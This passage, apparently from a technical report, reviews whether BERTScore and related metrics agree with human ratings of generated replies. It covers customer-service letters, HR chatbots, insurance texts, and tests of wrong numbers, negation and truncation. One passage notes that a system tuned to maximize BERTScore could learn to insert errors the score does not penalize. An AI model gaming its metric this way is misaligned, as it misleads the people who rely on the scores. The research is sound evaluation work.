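| BERTScore precision | −0.105 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.322 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.888 |
| BERTScore recall with idf weighting | 0.917 |
| BLEU | −0.019 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.090 |

F1, the version that Zhang and colleagues recommend for translation, did poorly on image captions, and precision was useless. A plausible reason is that a short, generic caption like "a man on a street" has high precision, since nearly every word finds a match, but low recall, since it leaves out most of the picture. Twelve systems is a small sample, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.75 for F1 and from about 0.64 to 0.97 for recall. Even so, the gap between recall and precision is probably real.

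LEIC, a metric that its developers trained on this kind of data, reached 0.939, but it also takes the photograph as input.

We can't tell from the translation and caption results whether precision, recall or F1 agrees best with people who grade emails. A team has a reason to look at recall separately if it mostly worries about unanswered questions, or at precision if it worries about unauthorized promises.

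### Same words, different order

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" use the same words but mean different things. PAWS, a collection of sentence pairs, contains many pairs like this, along with true paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues used it to test whether true paraphrases score higher than the misleading pairs. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen true paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading pair. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect metric gives 1.

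| Method | Ordinary question pairs | Pairs with swapped words (PAWS) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| BERT classifier trained on ordinary pairs | 0.963 | 0.351 |
| BERT classifier also trained on swapped pairs | – | 0.831 |

BLEU fell almost to chance on the swapped pairs, while BERTScore lost much less, probably because "Florida" gets a somewhat different vector after "from" than after "to". But BERTScore's 0.685 still means that a pair with different meanings outscores a true paraphrase in nearly a third of comparisons. The classifier did worse than chance without swapped pairs in its training data, but considerably better than BERTScore with them. This suggests that the information is available to a BERT model and that comparing tokens by cosine similarity uses only part of it. Swapped words are only one kind of mistake, and wrong amounts or an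 added "not" need separate tests.

### Insurance contracts

*JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) tested several metrics on texts closer to business correspondence. GPT-4 Turbo simplified 297 passages from French-language insurance forms used in Quebec. Five law students then rated, from 1 to 10, how well each simplified passage kept the legal meaning, taking off points for invented, missing or confused facts. This is a stricter test than ordinary similarity because words that are near synonyms in everyday speech, such as "automobile" and "vehicle", can differ in law. In Quebec law, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile.

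BERTScore's correlation with the students' average rating was 0.46, second only to that of a metric Beauchemin and colleagues had trained on such ratings (0.74). Sentence-embedding similarity reached only 0.13 with an English model and 0.06 with a multilingual one.

On a scale of 0 to 10, though, BERTScore was higher than the human rating for 82% of the test passages. Its root-mean-square error was 3.6 points, the largest of all the metrics. Some of this error comes from using raw scores without baseline rescaling, since a raw 0.90 becomes 9 out of 10. A raw score can still mislead anyone who reads it as a grade, because a passage that a law student would give 5 can easily get a 9.

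The 0.46 calls for caution because the metric used an English model on French text, which may have lowered the result, and because the students disagreed a great deal. Their agreement on legal meaning was 0.10 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so their ratings were a weak standard for judging any metric.

Beauchemin and colleagues then added pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated ones to the data. BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94, while its typical error grew to 5.1 points. The new pairs raised the correlation because they were easy to tell apart, as one bad system does in the five-system example above. The metric hadn't improved on the difficult passages. A high correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many of the test cases were easy.

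### HR answers at SAP

*Towards Optimizing and Evaluating a Retrieval Augmented QA Chatbot using LLMs* (Afzal, Kowsik and colleagues, 2024) describes work with the software company SAP on a chatbot that answers employees' questions about matters like payslips and leave. The paper compares ChatGPT, GPT-4 and LongT5, a smaller model trained on the company's questions and answers. One HR expert rated 100 samples from 1 to 5 on four qualities.

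| | LongT5 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| BLEU | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Expert: truthfulness | 3.67 | 4.09 | 4.41 |
| Expert: usability | 2.59 | 3.32 | 4.11 |
| Kendall's tau with the expert, BERTScore F1 | 0.332 | 0.192 | 0.077 |
| Kendall's tau with the expert, LLM judge on truthfulness | 0.651 | 0.667 | 0.432 |

The expert found large differences between the three models, with a gap of 1.5 points in usability between the best and the worst, but their BERTScore F1 scores are within 0.01 of each other. BLEU matches the expert's ratings even less well, since it scores LongT5, the expert's last choice, well above the other two.

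Agreement on single answers was weakest for the best model, GPT-4. BERTScore put about 67% of LongT5's answer pairs in the expert's order but only about 54% of GPT-4's, though these percentages are converted from tau and may be off because five-point ratings produce many ties. Afzal and colleagues observe that the OpenAI models write more varied answers than LongT5, which stays closer to the reference. Another possible cause is that most of GPT-4's ratings were high, since answers that an expert considers nearly equal are hard to rank. The high ratings can't be the whole explanation, because the LLM judge still reached 0.432 on the same answers when grading truthfulness.

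The judge, which used the G-Eval method, received the question and the reference answer, so it had more information than BERTScore. It wasn't better at everything, since its tau for LongT5 on readability was only 0.181, below BERTScore's. All of these figures rest on one person's ratings, a limitation Afzal and colleagues acknowledge.

### Customer-care letters

In *Retrieval Based Response Letter Generation For a Customer Care Setting*, Biswas, Cui and Ramnath (2022) studied 8,448 real email exchanges from a restaurant business and 14,938 from a maker of adhesive tape. They compared a language model trained on past emails with a system that looks up how staff answered similar customers, drafts several replies and picks one. They measured similarity with a sentence-embedding score, so their results are only indirect evidence about BERTScore.

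| | Restaurants | Adhesive tape |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the reference, simpler model | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| Similarity to the reference, look-up system | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Gain in similarity | 15.3% | 2.4% |
| Gain in expert ratings of relevance | about 9% | about 9% |
| Gain in expert ratings of informativeness | about 12% | about 12% |

Similarity scores and expert judgments both favored the look-up system. But the gain in similarity was six times as large for the restaurants as for the tape company, while the experts saw about the same improvement at both. A team that had only the tape company's similarity scores might have dismissed a worthwhile improvement.

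Biswas and colleagues had three experts rate a small random sample, but they didn't compare each letter's similarity score with its ratings. They had also replaced names, prices, dates and phone numbers with generic labels before training. This protects customers' privacy but removes details that a billing reply has to get right, so the agreement they found is not evidence that BERTScore matches human judgment on them.

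### Recent comparisons in other fields

In results since 2025, BERTScore can be fairly informative about human ratings or uninformative, depending on the task. *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (2025) covers four sets of human-rated software tasks, such as writing, repairing and summarizing code. BERTScore's correlation with the human ratings, averaged over three correlation measures, was 0.65, 0.47, 0.23 and 0.01 on the four sets.

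Replies are among the harder cases for BERTScore. *From Memory to Behavior* (2026) tests AI systems that imitate how particular influencers answer people on social media. BERTScore had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.28 with human ratings, compared with −0.01 for BLEU, −0.04 for ROUGE-L, and 0.53 for an LLM judge with access to the real reply. In one example, people and the judge rated a reply highly because it followed the influencer's usual approach, but the older metrics gave it low scores because its wording was unlike the real reply.

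In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), every LLM judge also did much better than every traditional metric at evaluating answers to statistics problems, although BERTScore did track the correctness of some models' answers. But *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) reports that traditional metrics did better than LLM judges on summaries of code.

Embedding-based metrics don't always agree with human judges better than word-overlap metrics do. *BenGER* (2026), a test of legal reasoning in German, compares metrics with blind human grades for 45 solutions. BLEU correlated with the grades at 0.70, and sentence-embedding similarity at only 0.32. The graders used a rubric based on the reference solution, which favors any metric that rewards the same legal terms. Solution length also accounts for part of the correlation.

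Some comparisons that look like validation involve no human ratings. Across 32 setups in *What Comes Next?*, BERTScore and a panel of LLM judges had a Spearman correlation of 0.70. The two automatic scores rank the setups similarly, but both could still differ from readers' judgments.

"Agreement with experts" can also mean agreement on something narrower than quality. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to find which sentences of a clinician's reply to a patient have a match in an AI draft. The model agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time on whether two passages had the same content, which is much easier to judge than whether the draft is a good reply.

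### Customer-service replies in 2026

The banking test by Cooray and colleagues is the most relevant comparison because it evaluated the same systems with BERTScore, an LLM judge and human raters. Three people rated 500 replies from each of eight models without knowing which model had written them. They saw a summary of the conversation and the customer's question, and graded each reply from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including tone and whether the reply suited the task. The LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded 6,000 replies per model on the same four qualities.

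| Model | BERTScore F1 | LLM judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.899 | 4.15 | 4.63 |
| Virtuoso-Large | 0.901 | 3.94 | 4.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.894 | 3.77 | 4.19 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 0.912 | 3.72 | 4.15 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.914 | 3.68 | 4.07 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 0.911 | 3.62 | 4.06 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.883 | 2.21 | 2.71 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.875 | 2.15 | 2.69 |

The judge ranks the eight models exactly as people do. BERTScore orders 17 of the 28 possible pairs as people do, which gives a tau of 0.21. Thirteen of those 17 pairs involve SmolLM3 or Gemma, which were clearly bad. Among the other six models, BERTScore agrees with people on only 4 of 15 pairs, fewer than expected by chance. The Pearson correlation between BERTScore and the human ratings is still 0.75, because SmolLM3 and Gemma are far below the rest on both.

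These are averages over 36,669 replies per model, so chance errors in single scores can't be the cause. The likely cause is that Cooray and colleagues trained the five small models on replies of the same kind as the references, so these models learned to write like them. They used the three commercial models without further training. In a separate test on 1,000 cases, a second LLM judge preferred GPT-4.1's reply 71% of the time and the reply from Qwen-3-4B, the model with the highest BERTScore, 15% of the time, with ties in the rest.

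Nine of the 11 pairs that BERTScore orders differently from people compare a small model with a commercial one. Among the five small models, it orders 9 of 10 pairs as people do, and the one it gets wrong is a near tie between LLaMA and Qwen. BERTScore therefore seems more reliable for comparing models trained on the same past replies than for deciding whether to replace one of them with a general-purpose model. Even for the first use, the evidence here is limited, since seven of the nine correct pairs involve one of the two weak models.

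## Wrong amounts, dates, names and negations that still score high

A metric's correlation with human ratings doesn't show which mistakes it misses. In business email, some of the worst mistakes are a single word: a wrong amount, date or name, or an added "not". Zhang and colleagues encountered this problem when they first tested BERTScore. In an appendix, they ranked 560 German-to-English translations from a 2016 competition by human rating, by BERTScore and by BLEU, with rank 1 for the closest match to the reference, and printed some of the sentences on which the rankings differed most.

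| Reference | Candidate | People | BERTScore | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lack of knowledge of the German language | lack of knowledge of English | 558 | 131 | 313 |
| On Monday night Hungary closed its border | Hungary had in the night of Tuesday closed its border | 413 | 135 | 55 |
| They got nothing | You got nothing | 428 | 174 | 318 |
| His car was still running in the driveway | His car was still in the driveway | 299 | 49 | 71 |

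(The first three rows are shortened.) People ranked the translation that wrongly changes German to English third from the bottom, but BERTScore ranked it in the top quarter. BERTScore also ranked the translation with the wrong day in the top quarter, and BLEU ranked it in the top tenth. Zhang and colleagues picked these sentences because the rankings disagreed, so the table doesn't show how common such cases are. They concluded that BERTScore has difficulty detecting factual errors.

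### One wrong token in 26

The double-charge example shows why a reply with a wrong amount can still score high. If every word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, the reference reply has 26 tokens. Reply B differs in one token, with 420 instead of 240.

Suppose that each unchanged token matches its counterpart at 0.99, and that 240 and 420 match at 0.90. (These cosines are invented.) Precision and recall are then both (25 × 0.99 + 0.90) / 26 = 0.987, compared with 0.990 if the amount were right. In general, replacing one token in a text of $n$ tokens lowers the average by

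$$\text{loss}=\frac{c_{\text{right}}-c_{\text{wrong}}}{n}$$

where $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the best matches of the right and the wrong token. Here the loss is 0.09 / 26 = 0.0035.

Reply A has the right amount but different wording, so it loses a little on almost every token. If its average best match is 0.93, it scores about 0.06 below reply B. A model that separated numbers better wouldn't reverse the order. Even if the cosine between 240 and 420 were 0, reply B would score 0.952, because the other 25 tokens match closely.

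Reply C adds "not" to "We have refunded". Every reference token still has its match in the reply, so recall hardly changes. Precision averages over one more token, and if the best match for "not" scores 0.60, precision falls to 0.976 and F1 to 0.983. In a real model, the added "not" also shifts the vectors of nearby words, especially "refunded", so the drop would be somewhat larger.

If the reference says "not" and the candidate leaves it out, recall falls but precision stays the same, so a team that looks only at precision can miss a refusal that the system dropped. A team that looks only at recall can likewise miss a refusal that the system invented.

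Idf weighting increases the penalty for the wrong amount in reply B. An amount that occurs in none of 999 references gets a weight of 6.9, so if the other tokens' weights average 2, the error lowers precision by about 0.011 instead of 0.0035. Reply A still loses far more by rewording. Idf weighting probably reduces the penalty for reply C's error, because "not" is a common word.

### Opposites with similar vectors

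The calculation assumed that a wrong token closely matches the right one. This is usually true even of words with opposite meanings, because they can appear in the same sentences. A meal can be "great" or "terrible", and a refund can be "approved" or "declined".

Saadany and Orăsan (2021), in *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*, tested this by making four altered copies of each of 100 restaurant reviews. For "But the staff was so horrible to us", one copy changed "us" to "him", which left the opinion intact. Another changed "horrible" to "nice", a third made both changes, and a fourth turned the sentence into nonsense ("But the team was so to him").

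Reversing a review's opinion and making a harmless one-word change gave average scores at most 0.03 apart on a scale of 0 to 1. This held for BERTScore, BLEU and METEOR, a metric that also matches synonyms. For example, changing "Their pizza is the best" to "the worst" gave a BERTScore of 0.86, while changing "thin crusted pizza" to "thin layer pizza" gave 0.90. BERTScore averaged 0.85 for the reviews with a reversed opinion. Nonsense copies of the reviews scored far lower.

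BERTScore did better on real translation mistakes. Saadany and Orăsan also had annotators mark whether 1,700 machine-translated tweets kept the writer's feeling. For tweets originally in English, the average BERTScore fell consistently as the number of such errors rose, probably because real mistranslations of idioms, hashtags and ambiguous words tend to change more of the sentence than a single swapped adjective. For tweets translated from Arabic and Spanish, scores for faithful translations and those with an error differed by only 8 points.

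A wrong translation of one tweet could still score higher than a correct translation of another. A translation that turned "happiness" into "anger" got 0.89, while a correct but freely worded translation of a different tweet got 0.52. A generated reply that closely copies a company's usual wording but gets one word wrong is more like the edited reviews than the tweets.

### Numbers as pieces of text

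Numbers are a further problem because a tokenizer may split them into pieces and the scoring formula doesn't compare their values. For financial text, *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a BERTScore of 0.97 between "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20%.

They also compare three versions of "Revenue increased by 3.56%", using 3.56%, 4% and 40%. BERTScore gives 0.9639 to the pair with 3.56% and 4%, and 0.9764 to the pair with 4% and 40%, so it rates 4% as closer to 40% than to 3.56%.

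BERT's tokenization explains much of this. It splits 3.56 into three tokens ("3", the decimal point and "56") but keeps 4 and 40 whole, so the sentences with 4 and 40 line up token for token. The sentence with 3.56 has two extra tokens, and "56" has no close match in a sentence whose only number is 4.

Huang and colleagues add that 4 matches 40 because the two share a digit. That seems doubtful, since 40 is a single token and the model doesn't process its digits separately. More likely, 4 and 40 have similar vectors because both often follow words like "increased by".

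If this explanation is right, the format of an amount can affect the score more than whether the amount is correct. Against a reference with "$240", a reply with "$240.00" may score lower than one with "$420", because "$240.00" has more tokens than "$240". Unit conversions have the same problem. In one of the translation examples from Zhang and colleagues, a man's height is 5ft 11in in the reference and 1.80 metres in the candidate. People ranked that translation 124th of 560, and BERTScore ranked it 551st.

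### What FinNuE tested

To build the test, Huang and colleagues collected 9,227 sentences containing numbers from social media, financial news and the annual reports of 55 large US-listed companies. They changed one number at a time and left the rest of each sentence alone.

Random changes raised or lowered a number within set limits, usually up to 100%, to produce nine versions of each sentence. Rule-based changes followed fixed patterns, such as moving a date by some years, adding a decimal place (3.5 to 3.56), multiplying by ten or editing the last digit (110 to 1100 or 11). A language model then removed sets with too many implausible versions, leaving 14,651 sets of random changes and 23,730 sets of rule-based ones.

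Each set went through up to three tests. In the triplet test, BERTScore compares the original sentence with the versions whose numbers are closest to and furthest from the original number, and the closest should score higher. In the ranking test, the scores should put all the versions in order of numerical distance, and Huang and colleagues measured this with a version of Kendall's tau. The cross-pair test takes two different sentences, each with one altered version, and the pair with the smaller numerical change should score higher.

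| Test | Type of change | BERT-base | FinBERT | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triplet, share correct | Random | 92.1% | 91.9% | 50% |
| Triplet, share correct | Rule-based | 83.1% | 84.3% | 50% |
| Ranking, Kendall's tau | Random | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0 |
| Ranking, Kendall's tau | Rule-based | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Cross-pair, share correct | Random | 67.3% | 67.7% | 50% |
| Cross-pair, share correct | Rule-based | 48.2% | 48.6% | 50% |

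FinBERT, a version of BERT trained further on 1.8 million financial documents, did no better than ordinary BERT, with differences under two percentage points throughout. The extra training probably doesn't help because different amounts still appear in the same places in financial sentences. Further training on a team's own past emails probably won't help BERTScore catch wrong amounts either.

Huang and colleagues write that BERTScore largely ignores the size of numbers, but it ranked the closer number first in 92% of the triplets with random changes. The vectors it uses clearly carry some information about size. However, the triplet test checks only the order of two scores, so a gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 0.1.

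### Is the cross-pair test fair?

The cross-pair figure of 48% is the most striking result in FinNuE and the hardest to interpret. The test requires something that few people would expect of a similarity score, so the figure doesn't necessarily mean that BERTScore is no better than chance at handling numbers.

One problem is that the test measures distance as an absolute difference. Raising a fee from $5 to $10 is a difference of 5, and raising a price from $2,000 to $2,010 is a difference of 10, so the test would require the two price sentences to be less similar than the two fee sentences. A person would probably judge the fee sentences to be less similar, because the fee has doubled while the price has risen by half a percent.

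The definition of a number's value also ignores units. Huang and colleagues give the value of both "15%" and "15M" as 15. Their rule-based changes include rewriting 110 million as 0.11 billion, which is the same amount, but taken literally, the definition would count that as a change of almost 110. Changing "1 week" to "1 month" would count as no change, and changing "1 week" to "7 days" would count as a change of 6. Some of the supposedly correct answers may therefore be wrong, which could partly explain why the rule-based results are worse.

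The same error lowers the score less in a longer sentence. Suppose a wrong number lowers one token's match by 0.10 in a sentence of 10 tokens, and a much worse number lowers it by 0.20 in a sentence of 40 tokens. The first sentence's score falls by 0.010 and the second's by only 0.005, even though the second error is worse. The cause is averaging over tokens, so this would happen even if the model represented numbers perfectly.

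Still, using one cutoff for all emails, such as "send every draft that scores above 0.95", works only if 0.95 means roughly the same thing in a two-line reply as in a long one. The cross-pair test checks that assumption, and its results are a good reason to doubt it. The triplet and ranking tests are better evidence on the narrower question of whether BERTScore reflects the size of a numerical error.

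None of the three tests quite fits a billing team's needs. An order number is useless whether it is off by one or by a million, and $241 is wrong if the customer is owed $240. FinNuE also doesn't compare a sentence with the wrong number to a paraphrase with the right one, which is the choice between replies B and A.

### How far the score falls for each kind of error

Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) covered many more kinds of mistakes in *DEMETR*. They took about 1,000 good English translations from ten languages and introduced one error at a time, using 35 types of changes. They rated some changes as critical, such as a wrong number, a replaced name or an added negation, and others as minor, such as a missing full stop. One of their number errors changes the year a consulate was founded from 1979 to 1997, swapping digits much as reply B does.

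The first test was how often a metric scored the original translation higher than the damaged copy. BERTScore did so in 98.1% of cases, both overall and for critical errors alone. BLEU did so in 78.7% of cases overall and 80.3% for critical errors.

Then they measured how far the score fell. For a reference $r$, a translation $t$ and its damaged copy $t'$, the sensitivity is

$$z=\frac{\text{score}(r,t)-\text{score}(r,t')}{\text{score}(r,t)-\text{score}(r,\text{empty text})}$$

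A value of 0 means that the error did not lower the score, and 1 means that it lowered the score as much as an empty text would. Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, later ran the same test on sentence-embedding similarity with the model all-mpnet-base-v2.

| Change to the translation | BERTScore | Sentence-embedding similarity |
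|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 0.044 | 0.01 |
| Wrong gender ("he" for "she") | 0.067 | 0.01 |
| One word replaced by its opposite | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Negation added or removed | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| Spaces put around punctuation | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Whole sentence in lower case | 0.33 | 0.00 |

If a good translation scores 0.95 and an empty text 0.75, a wrong number lowers the score by about 0.009, while writing the sentence in lower case lowers it by 0.066, more than seven times as much. A support agent who types in lower case and gets every amount right would therefore score below one who capitalizes normally and gets an amount wrong. Karpinska and colleagues observed that BERTScore is more sensitive to some minor errors than to critical ones. Other metrics showed the same tendency to a lesser extent.

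Changes to capital letters or spacing didn't affect sentence-embedding similarity, which is an advantage for informal email. But a wrong number barely changed it either, and its sensitivity to a replaced name was only 0.12, compared with 0.98 for an unrelated text, almost a full loss of similarity. This kind of score is therefore useful for checking whether a reply is about the right subject, but poor for checking its details. Replies B and C would keep almost all of their similarity to the reference.

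The test sentences were 15 to 25 words long. In a 100-word email, a single wrong number would probably cost even less.

Anschütz and colleagues point out that BERTScore was the most sensitive to negation of the metrics Karpinska and colleagues tested. This may be partly because a negation can change several words. In one example, "recommended" becomes "didn't recommend", which adds a word and alters the verb, while a wrong number changes a single token. Reply C adds only "not", so its score may drop less than it would for a typical negation in Karpinska and colleagues' test. Anschütz and colleagues also cite a test on 20 sentence pairs in which BERT-based metrics, including BERTScore, still gave high scores to negated sentences.

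### A wrong text that resembles the reference

Wrong replies can score high even though BERTScore reached 98% accuracy on the damaged translations. That test compares a text with a copy of itself that contains one more error. The wording is otherwise the same, so even a tiny drop in score puts the two in the right order. A team choosing between two systems, however, has to compare replies that differ in both wording and correctness.

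In *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, Hanna and Bojar (2021) used German sentences that each had two good English translations and one or two bad ones. They took one good translation as the reference and checked whether the other scored higher than every bad one. BERTScore succeeded in 75.5% of cases and BLEU in 36.2%. BLEU did no better than random scoring, which would succeed about 38% of the time because 71% of the sentences had two bad translations.

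BERTScore got every case right when the error was a misread ambiguous word, and 86% when it involved names or technical terms. It got only 43% right for small function words, such as prepositions and the ends of questions, and 40% for punctuation. In one example, the reference is "You're crazy, aren't you?", another good translation ends in "right?" and a bad one in "or?". The percentages are rough because some of these categories contain only a handful of sentences.

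In a second experiment, Hanna and Bojar used machine translations with known errors. Each came with two correct versions, a translation by someone who had not seen the machine's output and a human correction of that output.

| Error in the machine translation | Reference made independently | Reference made by correcting the machine's text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong word order | 97.0% | 44.4% |
| Wrong word | 98.2% | 46.2% |
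| Missing word | 97.0% | 46.3% |
| Wrong word ending | 100% | 50.0% |
| Untranslated word | 100% | 72.7% |

BERTScore almost always rated the correct version above the faulty one when the reference was an independent translation. When the reference was the corrected machine translation, it did so at or below chance for every type of error except untranslated words, because the faulty text shares most of its wording with that reference and the correct text doesn't. BLEU did worse in both setups, and with the corrected machine translation as the reference it rated the correct version higher less than 13% of the time.

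Many companies unknowingly evaluate a system against references that began as its own drafts. At JPMorgan, for example, the sent replies that serve as references often began this way. If an employee corrects one wrong date in a draft and sends it, the original draft will score very high against the sent reply. A competing system's draft that had the right date but different wording will probably score lower. A fair comparison of two systems needs references that people wrote without seeing either system's draft.

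Hanna and Bojar concluded that BERTScore may be better for comparing widely different systems than for comparing closely related ones or several candidates from the same system. In the banking test by Cooray and colleagues, however, BERTScore was most reliable among models with the same training. The two results are compatible if style is the main issue, because BERTScore favors whichever text is written most like the reference and so works best when all the candidates are about equally close to it in style.

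A third experiment was more encouraging. Hanna and Bojar used essays by English learners, which eleven annotators had corrected independently, and compared fully corrected sentences with versions that still had one to five errors. The corrected sentences scored higher on average in every comparison, but the difference didn't grow steadily with the number of errors. It was 0.009 for one error, 0.019 for three and 0.009 again for five. Most of the errors were grammatical, and a customer can usually understand a sentence despite those.

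### Replies that stop early, and numbers found by search

He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, tested a range of metrics by progressively damaging good texts. A metric passes if its average score falls as the damage increases, however slightly. BERTScore passed most of these tests, including one that negated a growing share of the sentences. Because even a slight fall counts as a pass, this result is consistent with the small losses that Karpinska and colleagues measured.

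BERTScore's F1 should have fallen when He and colleagues cut off the ends of news summaries, but it didn't. Recall fell, but precision rose and canceled out the drop. They suspect that precision rose because summaries of the same article tend to agree more at the start than at the end, so cutting the end removes the words with the weakest matches.

A support email could also score high with its ending missing. The apology and the restatement of the problem are easy to match and usually come first, while the refund date or the next step often comes last. He et al. recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight in F1.

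Recall alone has the opposite weakness. When He and colleagues submitted the entire article as its own summary, recall rose from 0.266 to 0.332, because a long text has a match for nearly every word in the reference. Precision fell from 0.181 to −0.177, and F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065. These scores are rescaled, so they can be negative. A reply that pastes in a whole help page would gain recall in the same way.

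In an appendix, He and colleagues used a program to search for damaging edits that BERTScore wouldn't penalize. At each step, it made the single-token deletion or replacement that kept the score highest. It often changed articles, pronouns and numbers, including dates and times. Changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the score by 0.28%, and changing "He" to "They" raised it by 0.17%.

He and colleagues then turned these patterns into general rules and applied them to the full set of translations, but the rules didn't consistently raise BERTScore. So not every wrong number raises the score, and most of them probably lower it a little. Still, the search shows that a system trained or tuned to maximize BERTScore could learn to make such errors, because nothing in the score discourages them.

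### Training a metric to react to "not"

Anschütz and colleagues showed that training can fix much of the problem with negation. They built a collection of 68,780 sentence pairs, half paraphrases and half contradictions. Some of the contradictions came from a program they wrote that adds or removes "not", and others from existing collections. The target score was 1 for paraphrases and 0 for contradictions. They also included human ratings of translations, so that the model wouldn't get worse at scoring other errors.

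They used this data to train NegMPNet, a version of the sentence-embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, and NegBLEURT, a version of BLEURT. BLEURT is a metric that reads the reference and the candidate and predicts a quality score without matching tokens. The table gives the two models' sensitivities on the *DEMETR* test, where 1 means the score drops as much as it would for an empty text.

| Change | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
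|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation added or removed | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| One word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Wrong number | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Wrong gender | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Words shuffled | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.05 |

NegBLEURT lowers the score of a negated sentence almost as much as that of an empty one. The older metrics' low sensitivity to "not" therefore depends on what developers trained the models to distinguish, and is not a fixed limit of language models.

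The other rows improved much less, or got worse. A wrong number still lowers the score by less than a tenth of the full loss, and a wrong gender barely lowers it. NegMPNet is less sensitive to replaced names than the model it started from. NegBLEURT's score hardly changes when all the words are in random order, although the training may not be the cause. Anschütz and colleagues started from a very small version of BLEURT that was already poor at detecting swapped words, not from the larger BLEURT-20 in the table.

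NegMPNet also scored lower on a collection of 60 standard tests for sentence embeddings. Its average fell slightly, from 58.8 to 57.2, but its score for searching text fell from 43.1 to 36.1. A company that uses one embedding model both to grade replies and to look up past emails would get better grading but worse searches.

The program that wrote negations works only on verbs, and Anschütz and colleagues acknowledge that it can't yet handle sentences such as "I have not yet been there". Business emails often refuse requests without using "not", as in "We are unable to refund the charge", "your request was declined" and "the offer has expired". The result for opposites suggests that some of the training carries over to other wordings, but 0.38 is well below 0.93.

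All of these measurements come from BERT, RoBERTa and other models of their generation, so a newer embedding model could be more sensitive to a wrong amount or an added "not". BERTScore would still average the similarities of individual tokens, though, whichever model it used. For numbers, Huang and colleagues suggest tokenizers that keep a number whole, vectors that reflect its size, and metrics that combine embeddings with a direct comparison of the numbers. The direct comparison is the easiest for a company to add, since a program can extract "$240" and "$420" from two replies and compare them without a language model.

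## What a business reply needs beyond resembling the reference

A program can check that a reply contains the right amount, but the reply may still ignore a question or promise something the company doesn't allow. Five requirements cover most of what the customer in the double-charge example needs.

| Requirement | In the double-charge example | Replies that fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Answers every question | When the money comes back, and whether the subscription stays active | E answers neither, and C contradicts itself about the money |
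| States true facts from the company's records | A duplicate charge of $240, refunded today | B and C |
| Promises only what policy allows | $240 as a refund or as account credit | B |
| Names the next step | The money arrives by Friday, or the credit comes off the next bill | E |
| Suits the relationship in tone | The company made the mistake, so it should probably apologize | The reference and A to D, which contain no apology |

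### What resemblance can show

Resemblance is most useful for checking that a reply answers every question, as long as the reference answers them all. Suppose a candidate matches the reference except that it leaves out the part about the subscription. Six of the reference's 26 tokens then have no counterpart in the candidate. If the similarity of their best matches falls from 0.99 to 0.75 (invented figures), recall falls by 0.055, about 16 times as much as for the wrong amount in reply B. But if the employee who wrote the reference overlooked the question about the subscription, a candidate that answers it will score lower than one that also overlooks it.

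A high BERTScore is weak evidence that a reply's facts are correct, because a wrong amount barely lowers the score. The customer's email can also contain mistakes. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests AI support agents in conversations with simulated customers, and in 12 of its 132 customer-service cases, the customer's memory of a fact contradicts the record. If the double-charged customer writes that the extra charge was $250, a reply that repeats that amount would score almost as well as one with the correct $240.

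A reference reply shows one outcome that policy permits, but not the rule behind it. In 71 of the *PersonaChatBench* cases, the agent must apply a rule to approve or refuse a request, and in another 34 it must escalate. A polite approval and a polite refusal may share most of their words.

An evaluator needs the service policy to check whether a reply follows it. *Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (2025) gives an LLM judge the policy, the customer's current question, and a list of weighted criteria. Desired behaviors have weights from 1 to 5, and errors have weights of −1 or −2. The judge considers all the criteria together and scores the reply from 1 to 5. It may still misapply the policy.

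Similarity to the reference can show whether a reply answers the customer's questions or gives a next step only if the reference does so too. The same is true of tone. Adding "We are sorry for the mistake" to reply A would make it a better email but lower its score, because the reference has no apology for the new words to match.

### Many valid replies to one email

Reply D, which offers account credit instead of a refund, will almost certainly score below B, even though B has the wrong amount.

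A useful detail can also lower the score. Suppose a candidate's 26 tokens match the reference at 0.97 on average, and it then adds "Please call us if it has not arrived by that day." If the 12 tokens of this sentence match at 0.80 on average, recall stays at 0.97, but precision falls to 0.916 and F1 to 0.942. This lowers F1 by 0.028, about eight times as much as the wrong amount in reply B does.

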